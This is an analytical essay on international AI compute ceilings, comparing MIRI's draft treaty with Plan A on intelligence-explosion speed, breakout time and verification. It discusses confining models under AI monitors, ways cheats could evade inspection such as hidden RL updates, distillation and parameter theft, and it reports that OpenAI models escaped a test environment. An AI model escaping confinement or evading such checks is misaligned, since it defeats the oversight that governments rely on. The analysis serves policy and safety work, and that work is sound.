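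Training time could also slow the loop, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson note that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, all the runs together would take no more than 20 months, however many there were. At 75%, they would take no more than eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would lengthen the path from full automation to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. The extra time would help a government that already had a treaty ready to sign, but it would probably be too short to negotiate one.

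### How much less compute would slow it

The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the research compute (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). The estimate comes from simulations with the group's own forecasting model, which cut the compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs by the same proportion.

A company with fewer chips makes discoveries more slowly. It also needs better software than its rivals to reach the same capability, and further improvements get harder to find. Progress would be the full ten times slower if further improvements were almost impossible to find, while only the slower pace of discovery would matter if they were very easy to find. The group's median estimate lies between these extremes.

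The estimate relies partly on the opinions of AI researchers, whom the group polled on how strongly software progress depends on compute for experiments. The group says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The group also has to assume that the relationship between compute and software progress holds when a company loses nine tenths of its compute, which nobody has tested.

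If a second tenfold cut had the same effect as the first, a covert project with 1% of a leading company's compute would take 36 years to do what the company could do in one. The ends of the interval give 12 and 64 years. Even if it took only 12 years, limits on chips would be very valuable once automated researchers existed. But these estimates are for cuts to a project's total research compute, so a training ceiling would slow research this much only if governments also controlled the chips used for experiments and for running AI researchers.

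The same reasoning counts against building up chips during a treaty. Using a factor of five for each tenfold change, Forethought calculates that if Plan A collapsed in 2033, the resulting explosion would be about 25 times faster than one at the start of the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. A training ceiling also carries some of this risk if companies keep adding data centres to serve customers and could use them for research after the treaty ended.

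### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Eth and Davidson assume that AI already does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is when people still do much of the research. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue without growth in staff, chips or any other outside input. Progress could double in speed, as it may have at Anthropic, without being self-sustaining, because companies keep adding chips and staff.

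They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Their condition is that three quantities must multiply to more than 1.

The first is the return to research, which is essentially *r*. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The second is how much an improvement in algorithms raises the index, which they put at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. For the product of the three to exceed 1, this has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% a point.

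By one rough estimate, AI has raised staff productivity by about 9% for each point that models' scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the current model when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Studies from early 2025 had shown no clear productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). On these figures, the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength it would need for automated research to accelerate itself.

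In Eth and Davidson's case, doubling software doubles the AI workforce, so the other two quantities always multiply to 1 and whether progress accelerates depends only on *r*. The current shortfall therefore shows that AI doesn't yet do enough of the research for the loop to sustain itself, not that progress would slow down after full automation.

The nine per cent figure may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineering is only part of research. It may also be too low for the latest models, because it averages over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

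The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list is that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is also growing faster than they assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. These figures suggest that the loop is probably too weak to accelerate itself today, but not by a safe margin. Naam's estimate that it would need to be five to ten times stronger seems too high.

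An acceleration could also begin and then stop. AI may be good at improving some parts of training and bad at others, and the parts it can't improve would then limit overall progress. Hardware also sets a limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can't get more than twice as fast. In a METR study of agents competing to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human experts kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This fits the view that agents quickly use up the easy ideas, though the data on the agents' progress come from a single run.

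Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress could accelerate in coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms while remaining slower in messier work. The proposed ceiling is also meant to prevent this narrower acceleration, which would be less likely to lead directly to an AI that surpassed people at everything.

### What remains if *r* is below 1

An *r* of 0.7 would rule out a runaway explosion, but the first year could still be dangerous. If the first doubling took one month, automated researchers would improve software about thirtyfold within a year using the same chips. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the total yearly improvement in leading AI systems around 2025, including the gains from more hardware. The improvement would also start from systems that could already do all the work of AI research.

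A faster first doubling would bring more progress early on. If *r* were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, they calculate that AI researchers would make about five years of progress in the first year, one and a half in the second and about one in the third. Progress would slow throughout, as the sceptics predict, but governments would have to deal with most of the change in the first year.

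MIRI's worries about enforcement would remain, since they don't depend on *r*. But a low *r* would weaken the claim that governments must act before automation or lose their chance. If the doubling time lengthened from one month to more than three during the first year, governments that had set the ceiling too high would have some time to lower it. They would still have good reason for a limit, but less reason to set it far below existing models.

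If *r* is well above 1 on fixed hardware, the ceiling has to be in place before automated researchers exist, because they could keep improving software without extra compute. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would quickly make compute-based limits outdated.

People who doubt an intelligence explosion because experiments need chips should expect controls on chips to work well, even after companies have automated research. They could reasonably prefer to have the inspections ready and impose a limit later. People who think AI labour can replace compute have more reason to want a ceiling now, but less reason to expect it to work.

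### An experiment that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues describe the most useful test, in which a company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human staff, so they suggest using AI agents for the extra labour.

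Agents would also allow the much larger differences in labour between teams that the test requires. Suppose some teams get ten times the usual labour and the same compute. With *ρ* = −0.2, the formula above predicts 2.8 times as much progress. If *ρ* were 0, more labour would help without limit, but the prediction would be only slightly higher, at 3.2. With a hundred times the labour, the predictions are 6 and 10, which are easier to tell apart. Past data come from companies that increased staff and compute together, so it is unsurprising that they have not settled the question.

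The teams would have to work for several months to show how quickly they ran out of good ideas. The company should also test the teams' improvements on larger models than the ones the teams used. If most of the gains grew with model size, a training ceiling would restrain automated research more than it appears to. A covert project could also benefit from the improvements if they helped small models just as much.

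The results would depend on how capable the agents are. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's post thought it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning from little data. If current agents run out of ideas after a few thousand dollars of work, a hundred times as many may achieve little even with plentiful compute. The company would therefore need to give some teams both extra agents and extra compute, and repeat the test with new models.

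As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. The answers would be rough, but companies could collect them within weeks. Managers decide every month whether to hire people or buy chips, so they should have some idea whether too few researchers or too little compute is holding them back.

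## Whether control is lost once automated researchers exist

MIRI wants a ceiling below automated AI research mainly because it doubts that governments could enforce one after that point. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but warn that new AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could keep control of much stronger systems by confining them to inspected data centres. Who is right depends on how much inspectors can see and how quickly a country could race ahead once it stopped cooperating.

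### What a finished model changes

A government that discovers an illegal training run can stop it by switching off the chips, but it can't undo the theft of a finished model, because a thief needs only a copy of the parameters, which works as well as the original. If a company published the parameters, nobody could recall them.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The sixteen H100 chips that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored buildings would need about 24 years to do that at their full rated speed. But they could run a stolen copy of the trained model immediately. Even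 at a tenth of that speed, they would produce nearly 8,000 tokens a second, enough for about 160 copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

The copies don't need fast connections to one another, so a government could spread them over many small sites. A thousand such sites could run 160,000 copies without any site exceeding the limit. This is the best argument for treating automated research as the last point at which a limit on training is enough, because after that point, groups of chips that were too small to concern inspectors could do forbidden work.

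But researchers also need chips for experiments. A thief with only sixteen chips would have 160 automated researchers and almost no computing power to test their ideas. A stolen model is much more dangerous in the hands of someone who already has a large hidden cluster, which in practice probably means a government.

A government could order one of its own companies to hand over a copy of an automated researcher, so it might not need to steal one. Ordinary security against foreign hackers would not prevent this. Other countries would need some control over what leaves the building where the automated researcher is kept.

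### Confining capable models

Plan A would give them that control. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would limit outgoing traffic and have guards search people for storage devices. The AI systems monitoring each model would report anything suspicious to people. Human experts, and AI systems playing the part of misaligned ones, would constantly look for security weaknesses.

OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, so confining models is already difficult. Plan A's data centres would have much stronger protection, but they would also have to contain much more capable models.

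A commenter defending Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement accepted that if confinement didn't work for AI systems as good as top human experts, the world would have to pause at a lower level where it did work. If that level were close to today's models, Plan A would need a ceiling not far from MIRI's. MIRI's remaining objection would be that people might discover where confinement fails only after a model had escaped.

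Most of Plan A's data centres would only run approved models, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was training new ones there. They could begin by slowing the connections between groups of chips, as MIRI also proposes. When the groups train a trillion-parameter model together, each update they exchange is a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Customers' questions and the models' answers need far less capacity. But developers have found ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates, so slow connections might not be enough. Inspectors could also erase the chips' memory at regular intervals and reload only approved models, which would destroy any partly trained ones.

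Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the recorded work to check that an approved model had produced it. If one output in a thousand came from something else, inspectors who reran 5,000 outputs would have only a 0.7% chance of missing all of the unapproved ones (0.999^5000), so they would need few chips of their own. But they would have to record everything that left the monitored chips and be able to reproduce the computations exactly.

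Reinforcement learning is a further problem because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks. A cheat could run these tasks on approved chips, disguised as work for customers, and update the model's parameters on a smaller hidden cluster. Even perfect records from the monitored chips would then show nothing suspicious, so inspectors would also have to find nearly all the unmonitored chips.

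Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips and add tamper-resistant controls later. Better controls would let owners use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. Cruder methods are enough for MIRI's treaty because it would switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. Plan A can't switch off chips on a large scale without giving up the AI research it relies on.

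### A secret project on the remaining chips

The AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips is plausible for the largest data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview about the plan, puts about 99% of the relevant computing power in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures concern the same plan, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

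Plan A assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that this effort would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

That does not necessarily contradict the group's forecast that, without a deal, AI would go from matching top experts to superintelligence in only about two months. The two months start when a leading company already has an expert-level AI and an enormous number of chips. A secret project would first have to build the expert-level AI. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalent chips, while the world has about 200 million.

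If the project stole an expert-level model, it could skip most of this work. Forethought assumes that each tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion take about five times as long. At that rate, a project with 1% of a leading company's compute would take about four years to do what the company could do in two months. This extrapolates far from a rough estimate, but it suggests that the decade depends heavily on nobody stealing a model.

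The decade also depends on how thoroughly inspectors search. If China hid 5% of its chips instead of 1.5%, then by the same rule its project would be about 2.3 times as fast, and the ten years would shrink to a little over four. But a project that couldn't replace its chips would lose computing power as they failed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought most of the chips would break after about five years of use.

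A much more efficient algorithm would help a secret project more than extra chips would. A participant in the same reader discussion proposed preventing this by letting only vetted researchers learn of new methods, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Restricting publication would therefore keep a dangerous method from terrorists and smaller countries, but not from the two governments most able to use it.

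*Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's model of secret projects as a current best guess, and says that team members had different intuitions and that more work could improve the analysis significantly. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, but governments shouldn't treat it as guaranteed.

### Chips that accumulate during the deal

Even if no secret project succeeds, Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. Forethought's Tom Davidson compares the chips that accumulate under the plan to dry tinder piling up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. He estimates that an intelligence explosion would shrink from a year to about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and to less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

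A reader of Forethought's essay replied that more chips can't speed up some work. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait that long to learn from it. This makes the one-day figure hard to believe. But even two months would be too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement, and so would two weeks.

Davidson also worries that companies would publish algorithms that governments then judged too dangerous to use, and that a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. More companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

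How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. Davidson says that someone who thinks the present course is 99% likely to end in extinction loses little by making an intelligence explosion faster. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. People who doubt an intelligence explosion because experiments need chips therefore have a particularly good reason to oppose Plan A's build-up.

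The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the new chips if the deal fails. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending coded permission. Neither side would have to attack the other's home territory, which should make a wider war less likely.

Davidson doubts this would work. The victim would have to detect the violation and act almost at once, because even a few days' delay could be too long. By then the cheating country might have copied its models elsewhere, disabled the off switches and sent troops to defend the buildings.

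He worries most that the victim would choose not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. Here the same fear would protect the cheat, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots, or the rival could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, these might make up most of the physical economy.

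China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Both countries keep some older chips in storage, out of each other's reach, and the American advantage in stored chips is ten to one. If the United States broke the deal and China responded as agreed, China would end up further behind.

Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. It would also give AI systems control over a military attack while people were still trying to work out whether such systems could be trusted.

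Davidson leans towards a different plan, which would stop the growth in chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but they would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. However, better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and they might produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which plan is safer. His proposal would limit hardware, as MIRI's would, but it would allow the algorithm research that MIRI wants to ban.

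### Breaking out of a low ceiling

In nuclear arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to break its commitments. Under a low compute ceiling, breakout time would be surprisingly short if it meant only the time needed to train a forbidden model.

MIRI's draft treaty lets owners keep their large data centres under inspection. To break the limits, an owner would first have to expel the inspectors, restore the fast connections between the chips and bring back staff who had moved to other jobs. After that, 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed could reach the cap on post-training in about half an hour, the main ceiling in under six hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. A country planning to cheat could ignore the treaty's withdrawal rules, and other members might then have only weeks to respond.

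But the new model would not necessarily be dangerous. It would probably resemble the best models from before the halt, and the country would still have to develop an automated researcher. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If those forecasts were right, a country that broke out of a halt begun in late 2025 would have needed roughly two to eight more years of research at the pace of an open race. A later halt would leave less research to do, and a country that left Plan A in the late 2030s would already have expert-level AI.

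This supports MIRI's preference for stopping early, but it doesn't identify a single last point at which a limit can work. Each improvement in the best existing models shortens the time other countries would have to respond. The largest drop comes when a stolen or retained model can do most of the remaining research itself.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by dismantling the chip industry. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The participant guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. That delay would give governments time to revive the deal if it collapsed.

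A defender of Plan A called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. The proposer replied that spies would probably find the project, and that even a successful secret AI would have few robots or data centres to take over, while Plan A would leave it plenty of both. This is a strong reply, but the proposer also expected little harm outside the AI industry. That seems optimistic, because the same factories make advanced chips for phones and ordinary computers.

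### What past treaties suggest

Treaties often fail for reasons that better inspections wouldn't address. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, three years before the treaty expired. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, about two years after it took effect, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

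Alexander uses those two examples to argue against a long halt, but they make treaties look more fragile than a wider selection would. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the ban on chemical weapons since 1997. But a treaty can remain in force while members break it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 ban, which had no inspection system.

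The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, expects China to do the same. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that the rules were not obeyed in China. It cites German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. This is a serious objection to any treaty that each country enforces on itself. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that places foreign inspectors in every known data centre, though it still applies to hidden chips.

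*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) reports Plan A's own estimate that its deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years in good condition and a 14% chance of lasting thirty.

On those odds, a halt that needs several decades would probably fail. Plan A needs about a decade but has only an even chance of lasting that long, and if it fails late, the two countries will have far more chips and far better AI. Short treaty lifetimes therefore count against both Plan A and MIRI's halt, and favour plans that leave the world safer than before if they end early.

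A rising limit also gives governments more occasions to disagree, because they have to agree on every increase, but each increase gives them a reason to stay in the deal. A fixed limit needs fewer decisions but offers less to an impatient government. Under either arrangement, a country could gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the limit the others observed.

### A trial of the inspection system

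A realistic trial could settle much of the technical disagreement. Governments could put a working data centre under Plan A's inspections and give a team of experts several months to defeat them, with help from the best available AI systems. The team would try to train a model, run forbidden research and smuggle out the parameters of a harmless dummy model, all without the inspectors noticing.

The 98.5% estimate gives a standard for judging the result. A country that secretly diverted 1.5% of its monitored computing power would roughly double what its hidden project had. Inspectors should therefore aim to keep undetected use far lower, perhaps at 0.15%, which would add only a tenth. If the team couldn't divert more than that and the dummy model stayed inside, it would be much harder to argue that governments lose control once automated researchers exist. If the team diverted several per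 cent or got the model out, the case for stopping earlier would be much stronger. Governments would have to repeat the trial as AI systems got better at finding weaknesses.

They could separately test the search for chips by having two teams work from different records. If the second team located 1,000 chips and the first had missed 15 of them, the first team's overall miss rate would be about 1.5%, provided that all chips were equally easy to find. But deliberately hidden chips would probably escape both teams, so the governments should also hide some test clusters.

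The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready, and automated researchers might exist by then. Governments could set a low ceiling in the meantime and raise it if the inspections worked, but they would go without more capable models for that year or two. If they allowed those models first and the inspections failed, they could still lower the ceiling, but they couldn't recover a model that someone had already copied.

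## How much training compute the line corresponds to

A government that sets a low ceiling while it tests its inspections has to put a number in the treaty. Nobody has established the minimum compute needed to train a model that can do an entry-level researcher's work, and that minimum would change with the training methods and data. Negotiators can still agree on a figure. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite that treaty because a numerical limit avoids disputes about what a vaguer rule means. However, training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, so it is a weaker measure of danger than a bomb's yield.

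### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI set the line at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of models that appeared safe in 2025, rather than deriving it from a forecast. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24.

MIRI put the ceiling below existing models partly out of uncertainty and partly because it thought those models might be close to dangerous. Someone just as uncertain who thought they were far from dangerous could have set it at the frontier or above. Companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes about AI speeding up work inside the companies. MIRI found it plausible that AI systems could carry out frontier research by themselves within a couple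 of years. It also distrusted the available tests, which might miss what a model could do with better tools or instructions.

MIRI expected one to two years to pass before a treaty took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the treaty's first day would match one that took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall in that range. So although both models exceed the ceiling, developers could probably train equally capable ones under it by the time it applied. MIRI thinks the compute needed has recently been falling much faster than threefold a year, in which case developers could train better models than these.

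One reason to set a higher ceiling is that violations would be easier to detect. Inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run. MIRI gave this little weight, and a reader of MIRI's post objected that enforceability should be central. The reader thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, which no government could realistically prevent. If that were true, raising the ceiling wouldn't help either, so the objection works better as an argument against relying on a ceiling at all.

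MIRI describes its choice as two gambles. One is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. The other is that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which developers need no approval, is too little even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards. Neither gamble is about automated researchers, which presumably take less compute to train than a superintelligence, so MIRI could be right on both and still permit a model that does much of the work of AI research. MIRI says it aims to stop before that point. That would require a wider margin below the compute needed for superintelligence than the gambles do, and MIRI doesn't say how much wider.

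### Why scaling laws don't give the answer

Scaling laws forecast a model's error in predicting text, not its research ability. That error is usually measured as cross-entropy loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* were always 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were always 0.6, the loss would be 0.51.

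This average gives every token equal weight. In a report on an experiment, one "not" may decide whether the conclusion is right, but it counts no more than any other word. A small fall in the loss could come from better grammar or from better scientific judgement.

MIRI mentions two ways to give the loss a practical meaning. One is indistinguishability. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how low the loss must be before a judge could no longer tell a model's text from a person's over a given length, such as that of a research paper. A model that met this standard could presumably do the research that such a paper describes. But a model might become a useful researcher long before it could pass for a human one, especially if it were trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A ceiling based on this method could therefore be too high.

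The other way is to relate compute to benchmark scores, as Pimpale and colleagues did in 2025. This requires the benchmark to resemble the real work, which is hard to achieve. For example, an agent can do all the engineering in a research project and still write a paper that experts reject.

MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt has frozen methods and data. If so, governments would have to impose a ceiling before they could calculate a good one.

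### Proposed ceilings beside known models

Other proposals give figures from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight of them. Four specify thresholds, and the rest focus on verification and don't set one. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP. The review lists Miotti's threshold as 10^27, a thousand times the figure in his 2023 treaty draft. The entry probably refers to *A Narrow Path*, which he co-wrote a year later.

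Some proposals include an intermediate level at which only an international laboratory may train models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a 2023 proposal of this kind, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). It would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

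Developers publish little about the size of their training runs, so most compute figures are outside estimates. One of the largest is Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| Ceiling or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's ceiling | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ceiling | 10^24 | 1 | 500 times smaller |
| 2023 treaty draft's ceiling | 10^24 | 1 | 500 times smaller |
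| DeepSeek-R1 (model) | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 | 125 times smaller |
| gpt-oss-120B (model) | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 | 100 times smaller |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' ceiling | 10^25 | 10 | 50 times smaller |
| TAISC's outright ban | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25 | 20 times smaller |
| Grok 4 (model) | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | the same |
| *A Narrow Path*'s ceiling (probable) | 10^27 | 1,000 | twice as large |
| Aguirre's ceiling | 10^27 | 1,000 | twice as large |

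Two good open models therefore took only four or five times as much training compute as MIRI's ceiling allows, but Grok 4 took 500 times as much. The best models of late 2026 probably exceed the ceiling by more. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a successor to Grok 4 in December 2026 would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 4,000 times MIRI's ceiling. This estimate may be too high, because Grok 4 was unusually large for its time.

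When Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10^27 in March 2025, he noted that no system had yet been trained with that much compute. At the same growth rate, developers would have passed it in early 2026. The ceiling may now be below the frontier, though he could not have intended it as a deep cut in training compute.

Aguirre wants his cap mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, so the thousandfold gap between his cap and MIRI's does not mean they disagree about how much compute an automated researcher takes. He says that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low, and he relies on liability and licensing to prevent it. *A Narrow Path* separately bans AI systems that improve other AI systems.

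A fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Miotti and Wasil recommended 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control* (2023), and MIRI chose the same number two years later. If training efficiency improved threefold a year in between, MIRI's ceiling permits models that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2023.

### Working back from a guess about the line

Someone with a view about current models can work out a ceiling from it. Suppose the best models of 2026 took about as much compute as Grok 4, which is probably too low for some of them but keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that a treaty takes two years to come into force, during which the compute needed for a given ability falls ninefold, and that governments want a further tenfold margin in case they have misjudged the line.

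| Where the line is with 2026 methods | Compute needed with 2026 methods (FLOP) | Needed two years later | Ceiling with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the best 2026 models | 5 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| At the best 2026 models | 5 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Ten times above them | 5 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 |

The first or second row fits the view that 2026 models already cross the line. A model that passes a test of research ability shows only that the line is no higher than that model's training compute. If the best models only just cross the line, a ceiling of about 5 × 10^24 would be low enough. If they cross it comfortably, a model a tenth the size might cross it too, and even MIRI's ceiling would be slightly too high. Anyone who thinks 2026 models cross the line would also want limits on the use of existing models.

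Someone who puts the line ten times above the best 2026 models would get a ceiling of about 5 × 10^25, more than 50 times MIRI's. That would allow ten times the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, but only about a ninth of Grok 4's. Without the extra margin, the ceiling would be roughly at the frontier, because two years of better methods would close nearly all of the tenfold gap. So someone who puts the line this high could still favour a ceiling below today's largest models, and would mainly disagree with MIRI about how far below.

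If the best 2026 models took 4 × 10^27 FLOP, every figure in the table would be eight times as high. MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would then look very cautious, unless smaller models could do the same research.

### What a FLOP total leaves out

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements about thresholds. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, but were divided on what role training compute should play.

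One reason for doubt is that developers can use the same total compute in different ways. Aguirre expects a developer with a fixed amount to use perhaps half on general pre-training and the rest on training the model to excel at a narrower range of tasks. He regards this as an advantage of a cap, since specialised systems tend to be easier to control. But a developer could specialise a model in AI research, and reinforcement learning suits the parts of that work that a computer can score. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and is far better than people at its task. AI research is much broader than protein folding, so specialisation would reduce the compute needed by less, but nobody knows how much less.

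Distillation causes a larger error. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 10-billion-parameter student model on a trillion tokens written by a much stronger model would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6% of MIRI's ceiling. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train its teacher would not count toward this total. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so many teachers would be available. Inspectors could refuse this run, because it is large enough to need approval and the approved list covers methods of generating data. A student with 1.5 billion parameters would be a weaker researcher, but training it on the same number of tokens would take 9 × 10^21 FLOP, so its developer could do it without getting approval or telling anyone.

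Aguirre's answer, in the appendices to *Keep the Future Human*, is to count all the computation behind a model's output, including the compute of any AI that produced its training data. The count goes back until it reaches material that a person has significantly changed. The total for the student model above would then include its teacher's whole total. This makes Aguirre's 10^27 limit stricter than the same number under MIRI's rules. But the internet is full of text that people wrote with help from AI, and an inspector could hardly trace where each page came from.

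Long reasoning at inference is even harder to count in a training total. A model uses about a hundred times as much compute when it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering as when it writes 1,000, but its training total stays the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's first reasoning models were an early sign that progress might depend less on large training runs. If it does, a model just under the ceiling could do work that once needed a much larger model.

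Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system may run, initially to 10^20 FLOP per second, which is roughly the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this is enough for ten million copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, each writing 50 tokens a second. A company could therefore run very many automated researchers without reaching the limit, and governments would have to lower it substantially before it slowed the research.

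How much compute a treaty counts depends on how it defines an operation. Miotti's 2023 draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process. A literal reading of the draft might therefore exclude most of a modern training run. The MIRI draft counts operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher, so developers can't lower their count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

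These weaknesses are good reasons to combine a ceiling with tests of finished models, but they don't suggest a better measure for the ceiling itself. Scholefield and colleagues list the alternatives researchers have considered, including parameter count and data quality. Parameter count is harder for regulators to monitor than compute, and data quality has no standard measure.

### The separate limit on older models

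MIRI's stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers any further training of a model that predates the treaty, so a developer couldn't resume pre-training an old model under the higher ceiling. The limit is 2.5% of the training compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.02% of that used for Grok 4.

The limit is looser than those percentages suggest. Suppose a developer wants to make an existing 100-billion-parameter model better at research. The model makes ten attempts at each practice task, writes 50,000 tokens per attempt and learns only from the best one. Writing the attempts takes 10^17 FLOP per task, and learning from the best takes 3 × 10^16. Within 10^23 FLOP, the model could practise on about 770,000 tasks. If inspectors counted only the learning and treated the attempts as ordinary inference, it could practise on 3.3 million.

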